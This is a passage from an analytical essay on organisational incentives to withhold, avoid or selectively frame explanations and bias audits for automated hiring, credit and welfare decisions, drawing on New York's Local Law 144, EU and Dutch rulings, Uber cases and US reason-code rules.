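The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate all potential violations or to set up a process for finding others without a complaint. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

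Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published in 2025. The risk of enforcement has probably risen since. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, describes a department with more money, more staff and a new data analysis division. Its commissioner since early 2026, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much attention hiring will get.

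### Whether hiding a bad audit pays

Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, which is $1,500 a day. The maximum could be higher, because the law is unclear on whether each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation. Their estimate already exceeds the $365,000 that the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay in 2023 to settle the EEOC's first lawsuit over automated hiring.

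The EEOC alleged that iTutorGroup had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had turned away more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied wrongdoing. According to the EEOC, one applicant discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. A New York bias audit would not have revealed the rule, because the law doesn't require ratios for age.

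Hiding an audit to avoid a claim saves an employer money only if it expects to escape the fine or fears a claim much larger than the fine. Suppose publishing a bad ratio would raise the chance of a $365,000 claim by ten percentage points, at an average cost of $36,500. Hiding the audit would then save money only if the chance of the full fine were below 7 per cent. If the claim were a $5 million class action, hiding the audit would save money if the chance of the full fine were below 91 per cent.

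While the city was barely enforcing the law, an employer could reasonably have thought a fine very unlikely. Almost any fear of being sued would then have been reason enough not to publish an audit, so it is hard to infer from the small number of published audits how much employers feared lawsuits. Employers that thought they were exempt would also not have published.

The calculation also leaves out the risk that a claimant who reaches discovery will ask for a hidden audit from the employer's files. If the audit gave a ratio of 0.60 and the employer kept using the tool, the claimant's lawyer could show that the employer had known about the disparity and done nothing. An employer that wanted to avoid this risk would do better not to commission the audit at all.

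### Choosing not to measure

Deliberate ignorance means choosing not to measure something because the result could be used against you. Wright and colleagues argue that Local Law 144 encourages it, because an employer without an audit has no damaging results for anyone to find. They cite the social scientist Donald Campbell, who wrote in 1969 that "trapped administrators" protect themselves by preventing research into their own programmes.

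Auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had not collected data on ethnicity or gender "because it's sensitive", and then claimed that their tools could not be biased because they had no such data. That conclusion was wrong, because a tool can disadvantage women even if no one records applicants' gender. But the clients may have been sincere about why they didn't collect the data. Applicants may dislike such questions, and European law restricts the collection of data about ethnicity. Another client had no gender data and assumed that half its applicants were women. That looks more like carelessness than a plan, since a client trying to avoid measuring bias would probably not invent the figures needed to measure it.

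An employer also has reason not to measure disparities if it cannot safely act on the result. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this discriminated against those who had passed, and that an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. The decision left employers freer to design a fairer test before using it. But an employer that checks its tool for disparities only afterwards may have to choose between leaving a disparity in place and risking a claim by the people who benefited from it.

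In some places, failing to test for bias can count against an organisation. Under California's rules on automated systems in employment, in force since October 2025, anti-bias testing or the lack of it is relevant evidence in a discrimination case, as are the quality of the tests, their results and the employer's response. Employers may therefore have to explain a failure to test, and can use evidence that they tested and fixed a problem in their defence.

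### Legal privilege over internal audits

An employer can also have its lawyers direct its bias tests, to try to keep the results privileged so that claimants can't use them as evidence. Workday's test results were privileged in Mobley's case. DLA Piper advises employers to consider a privileged review of their existing New York audits, so that they can find and correct gaps before the city finds them.

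In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what people tell a company's lawyers but not the underlying facts. An applicant's expert who obtained the hiring records could therefore recalculate the ratios. A company generally can't rely on a favourable test in court while keeping its details secret. It would also struggle to claim privilege over the bias audit that Local Law 144 requires, because it has to publish a summary of the results.

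The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives lenders a privilege for "self-tests". For example, a lender might send testers of different races to ask about the same loan and compare how staff treat them. A lender that finds a likely violation must take corrective action to keep the privilege. The privilege covers only tests that produce information the lender could not get from its existing records, so comparing approval rates in its own loan files does not qualify. The lender therefore has less protection for the calculation that would reveal most about its software.

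A broader safe harbour would give organisations a reason to test and correct their systems, but people already rejected might lose their best evidence or their right to sue. Lawmakers could reduce that loss by protecting only organisations that compensate these people, but organisations would then have to weigh the cost of compensation against the benefit of protection.

### Do organisations that disclose fare worse?

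The city of Rotterdam disclosed far more than most organisations. From 2017 it used a machine-learning model, first built by the consultancy Accenture, to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. It suspended the model in 2021 after outside criticism. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* later obtained the model and its training data, partly through freedom of information requests, and published their analysis in March 2023. They found that being a woman, young, a parent or not fluent in Dutch could raise someone's risk score.

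After Rotterdam gave reporters access to its model, the city received critical international coverage of a system it no longer used. Other European authorities refused similar access, so nobody could examine their models in the same detail. An official who read the articles might well conclude that refusing is safer. But the damage to Rotterdam was mainly to its reputation, and its disclosure was not purely voluntary, since it handed over the model only after long negotiation.

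The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, gives a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 it used a risk profile to choose whom to investigate for falsely claiming the larger grant. The profile was based on age, type of education and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Ethnicity was not one of these factors. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that the students accused of fraud came disproportionately from migrant families, and the education minister halted the profile's use. The accountancy firm PwC investigated, and in March 2024 the minister acknowledged indirect discrimination and apologised. That November the government set aside €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students, an average of about €6,000 each.

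DUO might have avoided much of that bill if nobody had investigated, so an organisation that thought only of its budget could take the case as a warning against honest audits. But journalists had investigated before the audit, so DUO could no longer keep the matter quiet. The audit confirmed the accusation, which made it hard for DUO to keep the students' money.

Withholding explanations can have far worse consequences, as it did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and used nationality in its risk scoring. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. The government resigned in January 2021, and compensation has since cost billions of euros. Secrecy alone can't explain why the consequences were worse than in the student case, because the harm to families was also much greater.

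These cases are too few and too different to settle the question. They also leave out organisations that stayed silent and were never caught, which would be the most useful comparison for a manager. In New York, the city and the Comptroller were more likely to examine employers that published audits, but the known result was a list of potential violations, most of which the city declined to pursue fully. No prominent lawsuit has relied on a published New York audit. Employers may expect disclosure to be punished more heavily than it has been.

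### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The risk from publishing a low impact ratio depends on who can sue over it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its open disparate impact complaints.

On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). In its view, employers need only show that a practice serves a valid business purpose, and selection procedures such as aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related. The claimant would have to prove that the practice itself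 caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative existed. If courts accepted this, a ratio of 0.70 alone would be of little use to a claimant.

The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule.

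An employer therefore has less reason to hide a low ratio from federal officials, but it still has reason to worry about rejected applicants. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute in 1991, and neither the president nor the Justice Department can repeal it. Applicants can sue without the EEOC's support, and Mobley's age claim against Workday has continued throughout the federal retreat. States can also act, and PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) reports that California's regulators are increasing their scrutiny of hiring software.

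The retreat may also give employers a new reason to withhold their figures. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.65 one year and 0.95 the next may have found a fairer test, or it may have adjusted scores by race, which is unlawful. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, has urged white men to bring discrimination complaints. In July 2026 she argued that even collecting workforce demographics "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination" (quoted in Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). An employer that takes this seriously might fear the record of its efforts to reduce a disparity as much as the disparity itself. That would give it a reason to stop measuring, whereas the older fear of disparate impact claims mainly gave it a reason not to publish.

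Lucas spoke before the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger companies count their workers by sex, race and job category. Companies have had to file these reports since 1966, according to Greene (2026) in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The reports cover employees and not rejected applicants, so they cannot replace a bias audit. But New York City's rules define the groups in an audit as those that employers must report to the EEOC. If that federal duty ends and the city does not rewrite its rules, an employer could argue that an audit no longer has any groups to compare.

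## Trade secrets, gaming and cost as reasons for secrecy

In 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute held roundtables with businesses, public bodies and charities about explaining AI decisions. According to ITPro's *Businesses blame lack of resources for not explaining AI decisions*, participants generally felt technically able to explain the decisions, but named cost, commercial sensitivity and gaming as obstacles. Gaming means using knowledge of a system to get a favourable decision one does not merit. Organisations seldom say that they withhold explanations because they fear being sued.

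The participants were talking to a regulator that can fine them, so they were unlikely to volunteer that an explanation might reveal discrimination. Trade secrets and gaming are convenient reasons for secrecy, but they can also be real ones, because some companies have valuable models and some applicants cheat.

### Copying the model

A lender that spends years building a credit model may lose its advantage if a rival can copy the model for free. Trade secret law exists partly to prevent this, because firms that cannot recover the cost of one invention may not invest in the next.

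A rival can learn almost nothing from a single refusal letter but can work out a simple model from a collection of them. Suppose a lender's software considers only years of credit history and card debt, and the lender sends every refused applicant a counterfactual explanation. The lender tells Ann, who has four years of credit history and owes $9,000, that she would have passed if she had owed $6,000. It tells Ben, who has eight years of history and owes $11,000, that he would have passed if he had owed $8,000.

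Each letter reveals one point on the boundary between acceptance and refusal. If the lender simply adds up points for each factor, the boundary is a straight line, and two points are enough to draw it:

> highest debt accepted = $4,000 + $500 × years of credit history

A rival who has both letters can work out that someone with ten years of history may owe up to $9,000, even though neither letter was about such a person. If the lender used ten factors, ten sufficiently different letters would be enough, provided the rival also had each applicant's full details.

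The boundary of a complex model is not straight, so a rival would need far more letters to trace it. Submitting invented applications and recording the exact scores would be quicker. In 2016 the computer scientist Florian Tramèr and colleagues used this method to copy models on commercial machine-learning platforms almost perfectly. One of the models was trained on credit data, and copying it took little more than a thousand queries. A lender can make this much harder by checking applicants' identities and not reporting exact scores. It also reveals far less by naming "length of credit history" as a reason than by stating the exact debt at which someone would have passed. The risk of copying therefore gives lenders a reason to limit precise counterfactuals, but little reason to withhold explanations altogether.

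A copied model would also be less useful than the original, because the rival would know which applicants the lender accepts but not which of them repaid. It would therefore copy the lender's mistakes without being able to find them.

FICO, the US credit-scoring company, publishes the approximate weight of five categories in its scores, from 35 per cent for payment history to 10 per cent for the mix of credit types. It does not publish how it turns a payment record into points. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argue in *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* that this leaves consumers unable to tell which behaviour counts as good or bad, and that financial firms use the law as a "shield" against scrutiny. But FICO's practice suggests that a company can reveal the outline of a valuable model without losing its business.

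Cofone and Strandburg think trade secrecy is poorly suited to decision systems. A manufactured product usually stays secret only until a competitor buys one and takes it apart. A lender might keep its decision system secret indefinitely, because nobody can buy the system and each applicant sees only one of its results. The lender may also have built it cheaply from data it collected in the course of business, in which case long protection would reward very little investment.

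They find the claim even weaker when a public agency has commissioned a system, because the agency already pays the developer for its work. A vendor that sells the same product to many customers has a better case, since it has to recover its costs from future sales.

The ICO says in *Benefits and risks*, its guidance for organisations, that the explanations it recommends should not normally expose source code or trade secrets. An organisation that still wants to withhold details, such as the weight of each feature, should justify and document its decision. That record could later be useful evidence of motive, because a specific fear of copying is more believable if the company wrote it down before anyone complained than if its lawyers first mention it in court.

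### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose after a phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

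The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not enable her to understand how the agency had reached the score, and that the agency had not justified saying so little.

That judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave her no further information. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the judgment, and the city replied that the agency had done enough. She then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to decide what information she needed. This included her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after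 hers, so that she could check the answer. The agency's concern had some basis, because a competitor would have found the formula and the scores very useful.

But the Vienna court had noticed that the information the agency gave CK suggested her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had led the operator to doubt that she could pay €10 a month. Trade secrecy did not explain this difference, which could have come from a mistake, a second scoring method or a misleading answer. The agency's secrecy prevented CK from finding out which.

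Under the EU Court's February 2025 ruling, a company that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must show the material to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret was therefore incompatible with EU law.

The Court did not require companies to give their algorithms to the people they score. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be an intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might satisfy the law, but this kind of explanation is also the most useful to someone trying to reconstruct the model. A company with evidence of that risk can now present that evidence to the regulator.

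The ruling came more than five years after CK won in the Federal Administrative Court, and it left the Vienna court to apply the law to her case. Even an unsuccessful claim of trade secrecy can therefore delay an explanation for years.

Two weeks later the Austrian authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade body. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably no longer be enough and that explanations had to deal with the individual case. Agencies claiming trade secrecy might have to show the authority the material, and it could fine those that failed to explain or cooperate. In a redacted decision published by the privacy group noyb (2025), the authority found that a credit agency had unlawfully made automated decisions through its "RiskIndicator" score. The agency had not told the complainant that it was doing so or how the score worked.

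Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has since limited who can demand such an explanation. A mail-order company looked up a man's score at a credit agency in April 2019, and two years later he asked the agency for his data. A lower court ruled that he was entitled to the logic behind the score because retailers could use the score to refuse customers automatically. The agency's lawyers objected that contributing "somehow, somewhere, sometime perhaps" to an automated decision was not enough.

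In June 2026 the highest court agreed with the agency and annulled the ruling. It held that the right applies only when a specific automated decision has significantly affected the person, and the lower court had not established that such a decision existed. This limit could help credit agencies more than trade secrecy now does. If a website does not offer a customer payment by instalments, he may never realise that anyone made a decision about him.

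### Gaming and honest improvement

Cofone and Strandburg distinguish gaming from other ways of using an explanation to get a better result. Much depends on the decision score, the number or rule that an organisation uses as a stand-in for what it wants to know. Disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The decision score is a loose enough stand-in to leave room for cheating.
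2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them little compared with what they gain.
4. The change improves their score without making them more deserving.

Suppose a charity wants to hire people committed to community service, and its software favours anyone who has volunteered for at least ten hours. If the charity publishes this rule, applicants with no such commitment can game it by volunteering for a weekend to qualify. If the rule demanded ten hours a week for five years, or about 2,600 hours, hardly anyone would do it just to get the job. The stricter rule is therefore both harder to game and a better measure of commitment.

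If an employer tells applicants that its software looks for experience with a particular program, it encourages them to improve their skills rather than game the software. Someone who takes a course in the program raises her score and can also do the job better.

The same explanation can lead people to improve or to game the system. If a lender tells applicants they have too much card debt, one may pay off $3,000 and another may move the debt to a relative for a month. Only the first has become a safer borrower, though both look safer to the lender. The lender can reduce this kind of gaming by considering debt over the past year instead of on one day, while still telling applicants what it looks at.

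People can also use an explanation to correct a system's mistakes. Amazon's experimental hiring tool penalised CVs that contained the word "women's". If Amazon had used the tool and told applicants how it worked, a woman could have removed the word from her CV. This would have raised her score without changing her qualifications, but the decision would have been more accurate.

Applicants cannot game a system through their age or past convictions, which they cannot change. New York City's school officials have cited gaming and trade secrecy as reasons not to disclose how their admissions lottery works. Parents can't alter a random lottery number, though some might exploit the priority rules that the city combines with it.

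Fraud detection provides the best argument for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of police who identify gang members by watching a secret hideout. The method is very accurate until the gang learns about it and moves. A bank may similarly rely on a sign of fraud that works only because fraudsters don't know to avoid it. The ICO accepts that organisations have stronger grounds for limiting explanations when looking for wrongdoing, but says they should still give as much of the reasoning as they can. In other settings, it sees relatively few risks in giving people more detail.

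### The Amsterdam rulings on Uber and Ola

Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain, tested the fraud argument in the Amsterdam courts. In March 2021 the district court rejected most of the claims against Uber. It found that Ola had made automatic deductions from a driver's earnings and ordered Ola to explain the main criteria for them.

The drivers did better on appeal in April 2023, when the court rejected Uber's argument that its staff had made the decisions to dismiss drivers and found the staff's involvement little more than symbolic. It also required Ola to explain its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding information relevant to explaining algorithmic decisions.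 The EU Court took a less firm position two years later, when it told national authorities to weigh trade secrets case by case.

Part of the dispute with Uber concerned automated flags that prompted staff to review drivers for possible fraud. According to PWS's *Uber Technologies, Inc*, a news summary, Uber resisted further disclosure by citing commercial secrets and how its anti-fraud systems work. The concern about anti-fraud systems is at least plausible. Research cited by Cofone and Strandburg describes Uber drivers who organised online to game the company's software, which Uber kept updating to close the loopholes.

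On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had not complied with the appeal ruling for two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. Uber had told them nothing about the flags. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court thought Uber had sufficiently explained its decision about a third driver. That makes Uber's silence towards the other two harder to justify, although their flags may have been more sensitive.

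The court called Uber's failure to comply "serious", as quoted in WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023). The penalty was €4,000 a day with no upper limit, and had reached €584,000 after 146 days. ADCU, the drivers' union that backed the case, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business interests. The union is not a neutral source, and protecting business interests can mean guarding legitimate secrets as well as avoiding scrutiny.

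Uber's revenue in 2023 was about $37 billion, or roughly $100 million a day. A penalty of €4,000 a day could hardly have affected its decision if it believed that disclosure would help fraudsters or competitors.

In a separate and far more expensive case, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 over automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint in France on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the French regulator CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority found that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud without any human involvement. It found the same for drivers with low customer ratings, some of whom Uber had removed permanently.

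Uber plans to appeal the fine. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that the company said its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent removals. Uber also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

Sterling reports that the authority also faulted Uber for not adequately informing the drivers, but its main objection was to letting software decide alone. This fine is therefore a poor guide to the cost of withholding explanations. In December 2023, after the same French complaint, the authority fined Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly, which is a closer guide.

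The fear of fraud also applies much less to low ratings than to suspicious trips. A driver who knows the rating at which he would lose his account can try to give passengers better service, while one who knows exactly which pattern of detours triggers an alert can cheat just below the limit.

### Technical difficulty and cost

The organisations at the ICO's roundtables did not see technical difficulty as a major obstacle. Cofone and Strandburg add that complex models are often only slightly more accurate than explainable ones. Even if nobody can follow a model's calculations, an organisation can disclose what it trained the model to predict and where the data came from. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in CK's case that complexity does not remove the duty to explain.

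But an explanation an engineer can produce may not help the person who receives it much. Bednarz and Przhedetsky argue that modern risk scoring can involve too many features for feedback on a decision to mean much. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several kinds of post-hoc explanation of a hypothetical credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The study had only nine completed questionnaires and six interviews, so the result is suggestive at best. It better supports a company's claim that it cannot yet explain a decision well than a claim that it cannot explain it at all.

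Cost is a more persuasive reason for organisations that would give few explanations, because much of it does not depend on how many people receive one. If the software that generates reasons costs $100,000 a year to maintain and check, a lender that refuses 10,000 people a year would pay $10 for each explanation, while one that refuses 200 would pay $500. The small lender could reasonably object, particularly if its loans are also small.

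A phone operator would also struggle to justify spending much to explain each refusal of a €10 contract. But a credit agency that supplies many operators can build one way of explaining decisions and spread the cost among them. US lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, so they can evidently bear the expense in consumer credit, although simple scorecards made the task easier.

A department may truthfully say that it has no budget for explanations, but only because the board never gave it one. The ICO concluded from its roundtables that company boards needed to give more attention to explaining AI decisions, so that they would provide the money and staff.

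### Error rates as a test of the stated reasons

An organisation hiding a badly designed system will probably give the same reasons for secrecy as one protecting a valuable secret. Cofone and Strandburg propose to tell them apart by asking organisations to publish their error rates for different groups and how many people in each group get a favourable decision. Publishing these figures should be harmless if the organisation's reasons for secrecy are sincere.

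The errors are of two kinds. A wrongful refusal turns down someone who deserved a favourable decision, and a wrongful approval accepts someone who did not. A rival cannot rebuild a model from the number of each, and an applicant cannot learn from them what to change. Cofone and Strandburg think the pattern of errors also indicates how seriously to take the claims about copying and gaming:

| Pattern of errors | Fear of copying | Fear of gaming |
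|---|---|---|
| Few errors in every group | Most believable, since accuracy may have taken heavy investment | Usually weak, since accurate scores are hard to game |
| Many errors in every group | Weak, since there is little worth copying | Weak, since the score already fails to identify who deserves approval |
| A moderate number, evenly spread | Sometimes believable | Sometimes believable, if gaming is likelier than people correcting mistakes |
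| A moderate number, concentrated in one group or of one kind | The organisation should first justify the pattern | The organisation should first justify the pattern |

An overall error rate can hide the concentration in the last row. In their example, a system makes mistakes in 10 per cent of cases overall, but it is 97 per cent accurate for group A and only 65 per cent accurate for group B. The error rates are therefore 3 and 35 per cent. If *a* is group A's share of the people assessed, then:

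> 3*a* + 35(1 − *a*) = 10
> *a* = 25 ÷ 32 = 78 per cent

Group B makes up the other 22 per cent, so out of 3,200 people, 2,500 would be in group A and 700 in group B. The system would make 75 mistakes about group A and 245 about group B, so just over a fifth of the people would suffer more than three-quarters of the mistakes. A smaller group would be even easier to overlook. If group B were only 5 per cent of the people, the overall error rate would be 4.6 per cent, although the system would be just as unreliable for people in group B.

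A system can also have similar error rates for two groups but make different kinds of mistake about each. Cofone and Strandburg cite COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict reoffending. Its overall accuracy was similar for Black and white defendants, but it more often wrongly rated Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to.

Gaming produces wrongful approvals, so a company that already tolerates many of them is being inconsistent if it says it must withhold explanations to prevent gaming. The claim is more believable from a company with few wrongful approvals. But if that company also makes many wrongful refusals, explanations could help many deserving people.

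Lopsided errors would not prove misconduct, since a food aid agency might rightly prefer feeding some ineligible families to turning away hungry ones. Cofone and Strandburg would make the organisation justify the pattern, and require more disclosure only if it could not.

They propose releasing the further information in stages. The organisation might start with its data sources, a general description of the system and its test results. If these raised more doubts, it could show redacted code or the full model to a regulator, an independent auditor or a court, which would keep the details from competitors and would-be cheats. The EU Court's procedure for trade secrets is similar. But the people who see the details must be competent and independent, and New York's bias audits showed how much can depend on an auditor whom the employer chooses and pays.

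### Problems with the test

Often nobody knows which decisions were mistakes. A lender, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can count wrongful approvals much more easily than wrongful refusals, which are the mistakes applicants most want to know about.

Cofone and Strandburg reply that an organisation that cannot estimate its error rates should not be relying on the system for important decisions. They add that such an organisation can at least publish its approval rates by group, and that a legal duty to report errors would make organisations collect better data. The first reply is too harsh on lenders, since even a careful lender has this gap in its data. Approval rates are easy to publish, but they may differ between groups because the groups differ in their ability to repay.

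A lender could learn more by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse. Suppose it approved 200 and 140 repaid. If it earned $300 on each of those loans and lost $1,500 on each of the other 60, the experiment would cost $48,000 and show that about 70 per cent of the refusals had been mistakes. But if group B made up 22 per cent of the sample, the estimate for that group would be based on 44 people, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Only a large lender could afford to repeat this often enough to get reliable figures for small groups.

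Errors can also be lopsided when a score is equally reliable for everyone. Suppose that in both groups 90 per cent of people with high scores would repay, and 40 per cent of people with low scores would. The lender approves only those with high scores. The groups differ in how many people would repay overall:

| Out of 100 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Have high scores | 80 | 20 |
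| Would repay but are refused | 8 | 32 |
| Would not repay but are approved | 8 | 2 |

The lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of the people in group A who would repay, and 64 per cent of those in group B. Cofone and Strandburg's test would require the lender to justify that gap, and the lender could answer that a high score means the same for both groups. A critic might reply that better data would identify more of the 32 reliable borrowers refused in group B. Publishing the error rates would start this argument, but the rates alone would not show whether the gap is justified.

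Organisations also have reason to resist the test because error rates could help someone sue for discrimination, even if they would not help competitors or cheats. A company that refuses to publish the rates can still object that they would be expensive to produce or unreliable, but it would find it much harder to claim that it was protecting a trade secret.

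## Vague and selective explanations

A company that must explain a decision still has some choice about what to say. It can give a reason so broad that the applicant learns little from it, or pick the least awkward of several true reasons.

### Reason codes

When a US lender refuses an application, its software typically produces a few reason codes, each standing for a short phrase in the adverse action notice. Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of such phrases, among them "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". In practice lenders list no more than four reasons, according to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019).

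Barocas and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model might favour people with two to four years in a job over people with five or more. An applicant refused credit for "length of employment" will naturally assume that she has been in her job for too short a time, and could harm her chances by staying longer. The paper quotes a passage showing that legislators expected refused applicants to learn "where and how their credit status is deficient", but an applicant given only this phrase learns where and not how.

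### The Bureau's two circulars

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how these notices apply to complex models. In the first, announced in May 2022, it said that lenders must give specific reasons for a refusal even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to Greenberg Traurig, this included models too complex for the lender itself to identify the reasons. On that reading, a lender that cannot explain its model's refusals cannot lawfully use the model to refuse people.

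The second circular, issued in September 2023, concerned the checklist. In the official text, the CFPB (2024) warns that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest box on the form when that box is inaccurate. If an algorithm refuses someone credit because of her profession, for example, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender regards her profession as a guide to her future earnings.

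A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops would understandably prefer to give the reason as "purchasing history", but it would probably have to say more, for instance by naming the type of shop. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

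Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents the Bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) gives the total as 67. The Bureau's notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), gives general grounds, chiefly that the Bureau wanted to reduce the burden on companies and was cutting back its own enforcement. It does not criticise either circular specifically, and it calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

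Lenders must still give accurate reasons despite the withdrawal of the circulars. The National Consumer Law Center, or NCLC (2025), stresses that the withdrawal did not change the statute, Regulation B or the official commentary, and the Bureau's 2026 rule on Regulation B concerned other matters. The warning against ticking the closest box comes from Regulation B's appendix. Lenders can now more easily dispute the Bureau's reading of harder cases, such as the refusal based on a profession, though a court may still find that reading persuasive.

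The practical risk now comes less from the federal regulator and more from states and private claimants. Two months after the withdrawal, for instance, Massachusetts settled with Earnest, whose employees had allegedly picked substitute reasons from a menu.

### Two true explanations for one refusal

Suppose Maria, an immigrant, applies to a lender whose scorecard has a pass mark of 90.

| | Rule | Maria | Points |
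|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 point per $1,000 a year | $44,000 | 44 |
| Credit history | 4 points per year | 6 years | 24 |
| Current job | 2 points per year, up to 10 | 5 years | 10 |
| Total | | | 78 |

The applicant is 12 points short of passing. She would have passed with either an income of $56,000 or nine years of credit history, and the lender can truthfully offer either as a counterfactual explanation.

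The lender has a reason to prefer the letter about income. Recent immigrants tend to have short US credit histories, so a letter about credit history might lead Maria to ask whether the lender is using it as a proxy for national origin. Hardly anyone would be surprised that a lender considers income. The letter about income would contain nothing false, but Maria would not learn from it that her credit history had counted against her.

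A US lender has less freedom in its adverse action notice, because it may not leave out a principal reason. But the official commentary lets it compare Maria's points with the average for all applicants instead of the average for people who only just passed:

| | Maria | Just passed | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 44 | 49 | 60 |
| Credit history | 24 | 33 | 30 |
| Current job | 10 | 8 | 7 |

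Her largest shortfall is in credit history when she is compared with applicants who just passed (9 points, versus 5 for income), but in income when she is compared with all applicants (16 points, versus 6 for credit history). The lender would probably list both, since it uses only three factors. If it used 200 factors and listed four, the choice of comparison could determine whether credit history appeared in the letter. Barocas and colleagues add that it is unclear whether lenders use either method.

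### Why post-hoc methods leave the choice open

Anyone who obtains this lender's scorecard can at least see where Maria lost points. Bordt and colleagues argue that even an expert who can examine all of a complex model will find no equivalent list of true reasons in it. One post-hoc method measures how the score responds to small changes in each input. Another compares the applicant with a reference group, as the two averages do for Maria. The two methods measure different things about the same model, so neither result shows that the other is wrong.

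The company can therefore influence the explanation by choosing the method, its settings or the reference group. In a constructed example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared one person first with her own group and then with everyone. Changing only the reference group moved almost all the weight in the explanation from one feature to another.

The paper reports more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German Credit dataset, a standard research collection that describes borrowers by 20 features. All these counterfactuals are true of the model, meaning that making the change each one describes would reverse the decision.

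The choice of model also affects the explanation. When the researchers trained a second type of model on the same data, fewer than half of a typical person's counterfactuals from the first model also worked for the second. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94 per cent of cases, but even in those cases they could produce quite different explanations for the same person. A lender with two equally accurate models could keep the one that produces less awkward explanations.

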